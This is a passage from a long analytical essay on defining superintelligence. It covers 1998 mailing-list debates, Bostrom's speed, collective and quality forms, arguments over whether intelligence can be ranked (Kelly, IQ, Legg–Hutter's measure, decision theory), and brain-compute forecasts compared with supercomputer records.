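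Hanson thought that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He had written in July that comparing us to ants implied "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind", which have plenty of concepts for describing unfamiliar minds. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, and he was confident only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He also described a superhuman mind whose conscious part might be no deeper than ours. It would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, because it would do a vast amount of sorting and comparing unconsciously.

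That satisfied Hanson on most of the question. In *Singularity*, on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording and turned to how soon and how fast the change would come, which he now saw as the central issue.

In *Re: The Singularity*, Hal Finney (1998) applied the analogy to insects. They probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so he asked whether they can predict people as well as they predict the rest of their world. In a longer version, included in the posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he answered that they do reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive in our company. We might similarly predict some simple things about posthumans without being able to follow their thoughts. This is a fair point, but predicting most of what a stronger mind does is not much use if the exception is fatal, as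 it is for a cockroach that runs from a foot but eats poisoned bait.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, took up Finney's suggestion the next day and reduced the matter to three questions: whether superintelligences would still need energy or atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade us by force. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and said the arguments changed every month. So he could state what our survival would depend on, which a goldfish could not do, but he could not predict whether we would survive.

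Vinge kept using the fish comparison. On 19 September he told Finney and colleagues that the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". In a 2008 interview that Orban republished in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

Later writers on AI separated the questions that the goldfish comparison combines. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that if you could predict every move of Deep Blue, you could play chess as well as it did. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew the criterion it used to choose them. A superintelligence could be better than us in kind and still be understandable in this way, so strong superintelligence doesn't require a gap as wide as the one between humans and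 goldfish.

### Three forms instead of two

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the weak and strong kinds with three forms.

| Form | What it is | Where it has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Does everything a human intellect can, but much faster | Long chains of steps that have to be done in order |
| Collective | Many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system | Work that divides into parts |
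| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter | Problems that the other two could not, in practice, solve directly |

Speed superintelligence is close to what was earlier called weak superintelligence, and quality superintelligence is close to what was called strong superintelligence. But the FAQ required a strong superintelligence to be faster than a human brain, so a mind that thought far better than we do but at the same speed was neither weak nor strong. Under the 2014 definitions, it counts as a quality superintelligence.

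Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually create the others, so in the long run it might not matter much which came first. The delay could still be long. Max More, whom Yudkowsky quoted in *Singularity Analysis*, doubted that drastically superintelligent minds would follow immediately from human-level ones.

Whether weak superintelligence meets the original definition depends on how we measure performance in each field. Bostrom plainly meant it to qualify, since he called it superintelligence. An upload of a competent but unremarkable scientist, running at a thousand times human speed, could spend a century on each of ten fields in one calendar year. In any field that needs little more than thought, it would produce far more good work that year than the best specialists. But the quality of its best work might never match theirs, even with unlimited time, because most people couldn't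 learn to compose as well as Mozart with a century of practice.

The upload would also have difficulty in the three fields that Bostrom named. Scientific creativity often depends on experiments, and the upload would have to wait for those. In conversation it would have 17 minutes to consider every second of talk, which should make it a formidable negotiator, but it would meet people no faster than anyone else does. It is also not obvious that a thousand years spent mostly alone would give anybody general wisdom.

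The 1998 wording, "outperforms", suits a sped-up mind better than the 1997 wording, "smarter". Vinge made a similar distinction in his post of 16 September 1998, writing that people who merely sped up their uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", though to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist". In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) defined a superintelligence by its "capability to remake the world", and speed alone might provide that. So weak superintelligence fits the definition if it is judged by results per year and the mind is good enough to start with. A dull mind running a thousand times as fast would not fit, whether judged by results per year or by quality of thought.

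The collective form is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's earlier account. Both accounts hold that existing organisations are not superintelligences. But in the later one, a future organisation could become a superintelligence by working well enough, while in the earlier one it would first have had to become a single intellect. The two accounts contradict each other on this point, unless one agrees with Good that tight enough communication turns many minds into one.

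Some people on the extropians list already thought that organisations should count as superintelligences. Sullivan argued in September 1998 that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and that the companies behind such products were superintelligences headed by human chief executives. He concluded that the singularity had already happened, at least as far as superhuman accomplishments went. Vinge considered the idea a serious possibility and called it Metaman, a superorganism made up of humanity and its machines. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. By Bostrom's 2014 wording, no existing organisation is a superintelligence, so this version can't have happened yet.

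## Whether intelligence can be ranked at all

All three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence assume that one mind can be smarter than another, which suggests that all minds can be ranked on a single scale, as people can by height. There may be no such scale if intelligence consists of many abilities that different minds have in different proportions. It would then be unclear what it means for an intellect to be much smarter than the best human brains.

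The objection that intelligence cannot be ranked has weaker and stronger versions. "Superintelligence" might only be vague at the edges, like "tall", which has no exact starting height but certainly applies to a person of two metres. It might be relative to a choice of fields, as the title of best all-round athlete depends on which events are included. Or it might be incoherent, like "the largest whole number", which cannot exist because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. Critics can have good evidence that the concept is relative and still be wrong to call it incoherent.

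### Hanson's version and Kelly's

Hanson raised the objection in 1998, in his comment on Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The goldfish comparison puts all creatures in one line by intelligence and supposes that none of them can understand a creature much further along.
2. The sciences of mind describe intelligence in many dimensions.
3. Whether one mind can understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds.
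4. People can think abstractly and know a fair amount about minds, so they could understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

To support the second premise, Hanson compared animals with computers. Animals have impressive specific skills but can hardly abstract from their experience or communicate it. The computers of 1998 had general capabilities but few useful skills. Neither ranked above the other, because each had strengths the other lacked, while people had both kinds.

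This is a good argument against the goldfish scale, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. Hanson accepted that minds much more capable than ours on many dimensions could exist, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in 2017, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". His reasoning has five steps:

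1. People who expect superhuman AI picture intelligence as one quantity, like loudness in decibels.
2. In fact there are many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and minds combine them in different proportions.
3. No designer can maximise every kind at once, because a gain in one costs something in another.
4. So machines will surpass people in many kinds of thinking, but no single machine will do everything better than people do.
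5. So "smarter than humans" means nothing.

Kelly's best evidence for the second step comes from animals. If intelligence were one quantity, zoologists should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla by it, but he knew of no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. He also compared the idea that species can be ranked by intelligence to the old idea that some are more evolved than others. Every living species has about three billion years of successful ancestors, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person.

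The animal examples are evidence against a complete ranking of minds, but some pairs can still have a clear order. A ten-year-old, for example, is better than she was at four in nearly every kind of thinking. If squirrels' skill with acorns made comparison meaningless, nobody could say that people are smarter than squirrels. Most people would still say so and treat that skill as an exception, and Bostrom's "practically" allows for exceptions.

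The third step is true when resources are fixed. A brain of a given size that devotes more neurons to memory has fewer for everything else, but a bigger machine can devote more to both. Kelly also argued that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. That may be true, but the definition compares a superintelligence with human brains, not with specialist machines. A general machine could be worse than a chess program at chess and worse than a weather model at forecasting, and still be better than every human at both.

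The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth, and even conflicts with it. To predict that no machine will do everything better than people, Kelly has to understand what it would mean for one to do so. His prediction may be right, but since it could also be wrong, the concept it relies on is meaningful. His evidence therefore supports the view that whether a machine is superintelligent depends on which fields are chosen, but gives no reason to call superintelligence incoherent.

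Elsewhere in the essay, Kelly asked why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum, since every other physical quantity seems to be finite. If it were, nobody could build a superintelligence, but the word would still mean the same thing. He also wrote that machines already exceed people in certain kinds of thinking, so people are not at the maximum in those, at least.

### The general factor in human test scores

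Erler and Müller (2025) observed in *AI as IA* that writers typically explain superintelligence as "more of the same" general intelligence that people have. Psychologists have evidence of something general in human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern across almost every kind of mental test, from vocabulary to shape puzzles. A statistician can use such correlations to work out one number for each person, the *general factor* or g, that predicts part of that person's score on every test. It typically accounts for a little under half of the variation in people's test scores.

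People who are good at one of Kelly's many kinds of thinking tend to be good at the others, so you can learn a fair amount about a person from a single number, g. But someone with a higher g can still be worse at music than someone with a lower one.

The general factor describes how people differ. All human brains follow much the same plan, and whatever makes one work better than another, such as good health or long schooling, tends to help with many tasks at once. Machines need not share a design or have abilities that improve together. Suppose a chess program, a calculator and a translation program are each tested in chess, arithmetic and translation, and each gets full marks in its own subject and zero in the other two. The correlation between any two of the tests is then −0.5, meaning that programs that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

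Machines that share a design and differ mainly in size might well have a general factor. But it would describe only those machines, and it might weight abilities differently from the human one, so it would not put people and machines on the same scale. The tests are also a problem. Legg and Hutter wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that tests that work well for people are "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a learning algorithm.

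IQ scores also stop being meaningful at the level where superintelligence would begin. An IQ gives a person's position among other people, with the average set at 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. If scores follow the usual bell curve exactly, the top person among eight billion has an IQ of about 195. No human population of realistic size would include someone with an IQ of 1,000, so giving a machine that score would not describe what it can do.

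### One scale for every possible mind

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale does without a human population. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, started from an idea that they distilled from many earlier definitions: an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals in many different settings. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a formula:

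intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V.

The *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An *environment* is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and Legg and Hutter included every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The reward conveys the goal without language, as a treat does for a dog. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can never exceed 1. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight in the agent's overall score is 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves it.

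Legg and Hutter had to give some environments more weight than others because there are infinitely many, and nobody can weight an infinite list equally. They favoured simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They pointed out that IQ tests also reward people for preferring the simplest explanation. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to continue with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the next.

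Legg and Hutter also had to decide how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another experiments for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. So the ranking can depend on when the contest stops, even within one environment. Their cap on the total reward avoids a separate setting for patience, because each environment then comes with its own timetable of rewards.

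In the Two Coins Game, one of their illustrations, a player guesses in each round how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. In a second environment, where each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head is right only 18% of the time, while guessing two is right 81% of the time.

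Compare a stubborn agent that always guesses one head with a learner that experiments first and then goes by the results. Let V be the share of rounds won, and suppose that the learner wins 40% with fair coins, because its experiments cost it some rounds, and 70% with biased ones. Suppose also that the shortest program takes 2 bits for the fair game and 3 bits for the biased one, so that the weights are 1/4 and 1/8. The learner scores 0.40/4 + 0.70/8, or about 0.188, and the stubborn agent scores about 0.148. (All these figures except the coin odds are invented, and the real sum has infinitely many terms.)

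A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so measuring K requires choosing a *reference machine*, which is in effect a programming language. The figures above are for a language P. In another language, Q, the fair game might still take 2 bits but the biased one 7, because Q has no built-in command for unfair coins.

| Agent | V, fair coins | V, biased coins | Score in P | Score in Q |
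| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stubborn | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0.126 |
| Learner | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.188 | 0.105 |

The learner is more intelligent in P and less intelligent in Q, although both agents play exactly as before.

This dependence on the choice of language is harmless in some related problems. Changing the language alters the length of the shortest program for a piece of data by at most a constant, and has little effect on how many mistakes a good predictor makes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the dependence is not harmless when measuring the intelligence of agents. A predictor finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently, so a bad starting assumption can last forever.

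Leike and Hutter's proof uses a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular set of rules, and gives no further reward once the agent breaks them. In a suitable programming language, this world has a very short program, so it gets nearly all the weight in the score. Any agent that a computer could run can then score as close as you like to the maximum if the world is built around its rules. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which by definition has the highest score on the original scale, can score as close as you like to the minimum. The two researchers concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

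In practice nobody would choose a language in which the simplest worlds punish every agent except one that sticks to a fixed policy, so ordinary choices may agree much more than the theorem suggests. But the theory has no principle for ruling out bad languages. Leike and Hutter wrote that researchers had tried to identify a natural reference machine, with "no answer" in sight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a way to fix one point on the scale, by choosing weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2, but this doesn't settle the order of the agents above that point.

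According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011), the universal intelligence score is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the exact value but never finish calculating it. Building a practical test from it is therefore not straightforward.

The inventors of the best-known single scale have both since used it more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with twelve others, says outright that it does not use the score literally, but to show that intelligence is a continuum. Its working definition of artificial superintelligence refers to a range of fields rather than a score. It requires superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", which is nearly Bostrom's wording of 2014. The paper also accepts that a real system's abilities may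 be jagged, far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others.

### Simplicity, and decisions with no best answer

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski welcomed the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejected the scale's appeal to Occam's razor. They knew of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complicated ones. People mean very different things by "simple", and superintelligent machines might disagree about it too. They accepted that simplicity is a good guide when the question is how much computing an algorithm needs.

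Legg and Hutter have a partial defence. If the weights of infinitely many environments add up to a finite total, nearly all of them must be tiny. Only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length, so the very complicated ones must carry little weight as a group, whatever the world is like. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with each bit, or settle which of two fairly simple environments should count for more. Dominitz and Manski are right about those choices, which can reverse a ranking, as the coin example shows.

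Dominitz and Manski's other argument concerns "general wisdom", one of the three fields that Bostrom named. In decision theory, a person chooses among options without knowing which of several possible states the world is in. One option is *dominated* if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Nearly all theorists agree on discarding dominated options, but there is no single best way to choose among the rest. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting".

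Suppose a health service has to prepare for a flu season that could be mild or severe. The table gives invented scores for how well each plan turns out. *Regret* is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the season that comes.

| Plan | Mild | Severe | Average, if mild is 80% likely | Worst result | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy no extra vaccine | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 45 |
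| Vaccinate the elderly | 70 | 40 | 64 | 40 | 30 |
| Vaccinate everyone | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Vaccinate everyone, with a dearer vaccine that works no better | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Nobody should choose the more expensive vaccine, because the cheaper one does better in both seasons. Among the remaining options, a planner who goes by the average buys no extra vaccine, one who wants the best worst-case result vaccinates everyone, and one who wants to minimize the largest possible regret vaccinates the elderly. All three can do the arithmetic perfectly, so more intelligence would not make them agree. Even a superintelligence would have no fourth answer that was best by every rule.

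The Legg–Hutter scale is a weighted average, so using it already means judging agents by their average result rather than their worst. In the coin example, the learner's worst result is 0.40 and the stubborn agent's is 0.18, so someone who goes by the worst result would prefer the learner in either language.

Wisdom can still be compared. A person who keeps choosing dominated options is less wise than one who never does. Dominitz and Manski also argue that people show intelligence in deciding which states of the world are realistic. A fool may be certain of something for no good reason, or may ignore good evidence and treat everything as possible. Dominitz and Manski admit that "realistic" and "credible" are vague words, so their account of intelligence is also somewhat vague. But a mind could be much better than any human at avoiding both mistakes, and that would be a large part of being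 wiser.

A superintelligence could not infer more than its data and assumptions allow. In one poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people the pollsters approached had responded. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling more people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. To narrow it, a superintelligence, like any pollster, would need a different kind of data or a believable assumption about the nonrespondents.

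Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning will outdo people at finding believable assumptions, but they call it "foolhardy" to rule out a future form of intelligence with a better method. They also don't judge between values. Decision theory takes as given what the decision-maker wants, so two advisers can understand a situation equally well and recommend different things because they care about different results. By Dominitz and Manski's argument, "much wiser than the best human" makes sense up to a point. Past that point, the ranking depends on a rule for handling uncertainty and on a set of values, and greater intelligence doesn't supply either.

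### Comparing minds field by field

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gave a simple reply to Kelly's essay shortly after it appeared. Playing centre field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at each of these skills, and is therefore vastly better at the position overall. Intelligence may also have many dimensions, but one mind can still be more intelligent than another by being ahead in all of them.

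This reply relies on dominance, as the earlier test of superintelligence does when it allows no exceptions. It doesn't need a common unit for mathematics and music, so it avoids the dispute over weights and reference machines. It also works whether or not machines have a general factor. The post left open whether machine intelligence will remain a bundle of separate capabilities or somebody will unify them. If it remains a bundle, the post predicts that machines will overtake people gradually, one dimension at a time, with a long period in which each side is better at some things. There would then be no single moment at which machines became smarter than people.

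A reader who commented on the post found its weak point. Coaches know the component skills of centre fielding and can measure them objectively, but it is doubtful that anyone can do the same for intelligence. Poetry is an obvious difficulty. Suppose three critics rank a machine and two human poets, Ann and Ben:

- The first puts the machine first, then Ann, then Ben.
- The second puts Ann first, then Ben, then the machine.
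- The third puts Ben first, then the machine, then Ann.

Two out of three critics prefer the machine to Ann, two prefer Ann to Ben, and two prefer Ben to the machine. These majority preferences form a cycle, so even within this one field they don't provide the ranking that dominance depends on.

A large enough lead would solve the problem in many fields. If every critic ranked the machine first, their disagreement about Ann and Ben would not matter. So disagreement between judges often makes the concept vague only in close contests. The difficulty is more serious where the judges want different things, as the three flu planners did. A poem that is perfect by one school's standards may be a failure by another's, and no amount of skill will satisfy both.

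Dominance also doesn't fully meet Bostrom's definition, because a mind can be better in every field without being "much" smarter. Meeting it requires some idea of how far ahead the mind is in each field. This can often be measured without a common scale, for instance by counting how many games out of a hundred the machine wins, or how often experts prefer its work in blind comparisons. Someone still has to decide how large a lead counts as "much".

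The choice of how finely to divide the fields is harder to avoid. It decided whether mind B passed in the ten-field example, and it also affects dominance, because people may be ahead of squirrels in "memory" but not in "remembering where several thousand acorns are". At the extreme, somebody could count every environment that a computer could simulate as a separate field. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent then dominates any other, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment favours the apparently stupider one. For example, an environment might ask what two and two make and permanently stop rewarding any agent that answers "four".

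"Practically every" doesn't help when the list of fields is infinite. The share of fields in which a mind falls short has no definite value unless someone assigns weights to the fields, and then the choice of language matters again. So a superintelligence that has to beat people in every conceivable environment is an incoherent idea. Good's "all the intellectual activities" would be incoherent too if it covered all these environments, but he and Bostrom meant activities that people engage in. The usual remedy, found in Bostrom's 2014 wording and in Genewein and colleagues, is to count only fields that interest human beings. People can write a finite list of those, though not everyone would write the same one.

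Whether a mind counts as a superintelligence depends on the list used, and the boundary is vague. The choice of list matters most for a mind with uneven abilities, which might qualify under a chemist's list but not a composer's. A mind far ahead of the best specialists in nearly everything on both lists would qualify under either.

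## Computing power and the human brain

Even if everyone agreed on a list of fields, transhumanists would still have needed a reason to expect a superintelligence by 2050. Bostrom set out the fullest argument for an early date in his 1998 paper. It has four premises:

1. Computers will soon have as much processing power as a human brain.
2. Researchers will find software that puts this power to use, and so build human-level AI.
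3. Human-level AI will soon lead to superintelligence.
4. People will choose to build it, even if others object.

The argument needs all four premises to hold. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of holding in time, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four do is about 41%. These numbers are invented, but they show how Bostrom could find every step plausible and still put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

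Bostrom could calculate dates only for the first premise. To do so, he needed the number of operations per second (ops) that a brain performs and the rate at which computers were getting faster.

### Two estimates of the brain

The higher estimate comes from counting the signals that pass between neurons through junctions called synapses. Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the signals per second, and the amount of computing each signal represents. He did this calculation twice, with different inputs.

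| | 1998 paper | 2003 FAQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Signals per second at each synapse | 100 | 100 |
| Computing per signal | 5 bits | 10 instructions |
| Product | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^17 |
| Result as Bostrom gave it | 10^17 | 10^17 |

The two versions agree only because he rounded the first one down. He also changed the unit in the last input. Bits measure information and instructions measure work, and he didn't explain in the paper why one bit should require one operation. But the two products differ by a factor of 2.5, and several of the inputs could be wrong by more than that.

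Bostrom thought the true figure couldn't be much higher than 10^17 and might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the background noise. He accepted that the precise timing of signals might matter, which could multiply the estimate by ten, but he thought his other inputs were already too high.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the lower estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and so detects edges or movement about ten million times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take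 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

The estimate depends most on the last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Bostrom described the method as working out the capacity of one neuron and multiplying by the number of neurons, but Moravec scaled by size. By Moravec's own counts, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would have given an estimate a hundred times lower, 10^12, which the fastest computer of 1997 had already passed. Size may be the better guide, since a neuron with thousands of synapses takes up more room than a small retinal one and probably does more.

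Moravec also checked his figure against chess. He rated Deep Blue at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because nobody had measured that fraction. A fraction of a third would put the brain at about 10^13 instructions per second, and a three-thousandth would put it at about 10^16.

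### From a 1997 computer to a date

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching a target speed would take log2(target ÷ (1.5 × 10^12)) doublings. Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take either 12 months, based on the most recent data, or the more usual 18 months.

| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
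| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 to 2024 |

His dates for the higher estimate fit 2.5 × 10^17 much better than 10^17, so he probably calculated them before rounding the estimate down. For the lower estimate, he allowed about a year more than the arithmetic requires.

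Errors about the brain have little effect on a forecast of this kind. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as Bostrom thought, the date moves by only 3.3 years with 12-month doublings, or five years with 18-month ones. Even the thousandfold gap between his two estimates changes the date by only 10 to 15 years. The forecast is more sensitive to the doublings slowing down or stopping.

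These dates were for the world's best supercomputers, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get equally powerful machines. Moravec explained the delay by arguing that nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitating one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

### What the supercomputers did

The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a standard set of equations. It counts floating-point operations, which are arithmetic operations on numbers written in a form like scientific notation. These are close enough to what Bostrom meant by "ops" to check his dates, though not exactly the same.

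IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations per second in the first half of 2005, and TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists it at 1.368 × 10^14. In his third postscript, written that October, Bostrom noted that it had reached 2.6 × 10^14, exceeding Moravec's estimate. His 2000 postscript had been too optimistic, predicting that Blue Gene would exceed 10^15 and be ready around 2005. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005), from November, lists Blue Gene/L at 2.806 × 10^14, still the only machine above 10^14.

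Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine to pass 10^17 operations per second, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018). TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) lists its measured speed as 1.223 × 10^17. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which came online in June 2016, had a theoretical peak of 1.25 × 10^17 but never got above 9.3 × 10^16 in the test. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku had passed the unrounded target of 2.5 × 10^17. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) put its speed at about 4 × 10^17.

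All these dates fall within Bostrom's ranges. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), 27 machines ran at 10^17 or faster by November 2026. The fastest was China's LineShine, which TOP500 (2026) lists at 2.198 × 10^18.

| Machine | Date | Operations per second | Cores | Power | Doubling time since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
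| Fastest of 1997 | December 1997 | 1.5 × 10^12 | | | |
| Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | 1.368 × 10^14 | 65,536 | 0.7 MW | 14 months |
| Summit | June 2018 | 1.223 × 10^17 | 2.3 million | 8.8 MW | 16 months |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.198 × 10^18 | 13.8 million | 42.2 MW | 23 months |

Growth in computing power ran between Bostrom's two rates for twenty years and then fell below both. It also came to depend less on efficiency and more on using more electricity. Summit used about 12 times as much electricity as Blue Gene/L and did about 73 times as much computing per watt. LineShine uses nearly five times as much electricity as Summit but does less than four times as much computing per watt. Even Germany's Jupiter Booster, the most efficient of the current top five, does only four to five times as much per watt as Summit did.

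"Operations per second" has also become an ambiguous unit, because a computer's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. The American supercomputer Lux, described in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), can do 3.17 × 10^17 operations per second on the 64-bit numbers that physicists use. On 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running some AI systems, it can do 4 × 10^19, which is 126 times as many, or about seven doublings. Nobody knows how many bits of precision a synapse corresponds to, so the choice of precision alone can move the date of "human-equivalent hardware" by seven to ten years.

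### What happened to Moore's law

Bostrom stated Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months. In 1975, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore had predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every two years. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* attributes the 18-month figure to his colleague David House, who reasoned that chip speed would increase a little faster than the number of components.

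Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip and run it at a higher clock speed without overheating. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (2025) says this pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. The Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end to 2007, when clock speeds stopped rising. The pattern ended because engineers could not lower voltages much below one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

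Bostrom expected the silicon technology of his day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, and he didn't trust Moore's law to predict much beyond 2012. He suggested getting around the problem by connecting many moderately fast processors, since the brain also works in parallel. Supercomputer builders did this, so his dates held up even though Moore's law, as he stated it, did not.

Bostrom preferred to measure computing power per dollar, and his figures allow a rough check. In 1997 the US government ordered a 3 × 10^12 ops machine for $94 million. Carlsmith puts Fugaku's cost at about $1 billion, including the development of its technology. Fugaku delivered about 12,500 times as much computing power per dollar as the machine ordered in 1997, or one doubling every 20 months before adjusting for inflation. This is slightly below the slower of Bostrom's two rates.

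This trend may not last. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) gave up a position he had defended for over 40 years, because the cost per square centimetre of chip was rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. *Is Moore's law dead?*, from the research institute imec, explains that engineers can still make transistors smaller, but at much higher cost.

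Memory has fallen further behind. Bostrom wrote that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and concluded that a machine fast enough to match a brain would have enough memory too. But the cost of a byte of ordinary computer memory has been flat for over a decade, according to *The Future of Memory* (2025). Lux's processors have a total of 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, about one byte for every 300 operations per second, even at 64-bit precision. That may still be enough, depending on how much memory each synapse requires. Bostrom's figures imply 5 × 10^14 synapses, so at one byte each, which he thought reasonable, Lux has twice the memory it needs. At 100 bytes each, the most he considered likely, it has about 2% of what it needs.

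### Later estimates

In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer in enough detail to make an upload. They estimated that a real-time emulation would take about 10^18 operations per second if modelling each neuron's signals were enough, 10^22 if the electrical behaviour of the neuron's parts also mattered, and 10^25 if its chemistry did too. Only LineShine and a few other machines have reached the lowest figure.

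The third postscript gives another high estimate, based on the Blue Brain project's plan to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail on a computer that did 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for an entire brain. That is correct for 10^10 neurons, but the 10^11 he had assumed elsewhere would give about 2 × 10^20. He may have been counting only the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

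These figures are so high because copying a brain is harder than matching its abilities. An emulation has to reproduce every detail that might matter, while someone designing an AI can leave out details that turn out to be unnecessary. Bostrom's dates were for a machine that matched the brain's abilities. Uploading a person, as transhumanists hoped to do with themselves, could take much longer.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, asked only about matching the brain's performance. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. Two of his methods resemble Bostrom's and Moravec's. He estimated the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and he scaled up from the retina and the visual cortex. A third method used physics to suggest an upper limit on how much computing the brain could be doing, based on the small, known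 amount of energy the brain uses and the theoretical minimum needed to erase one bit.

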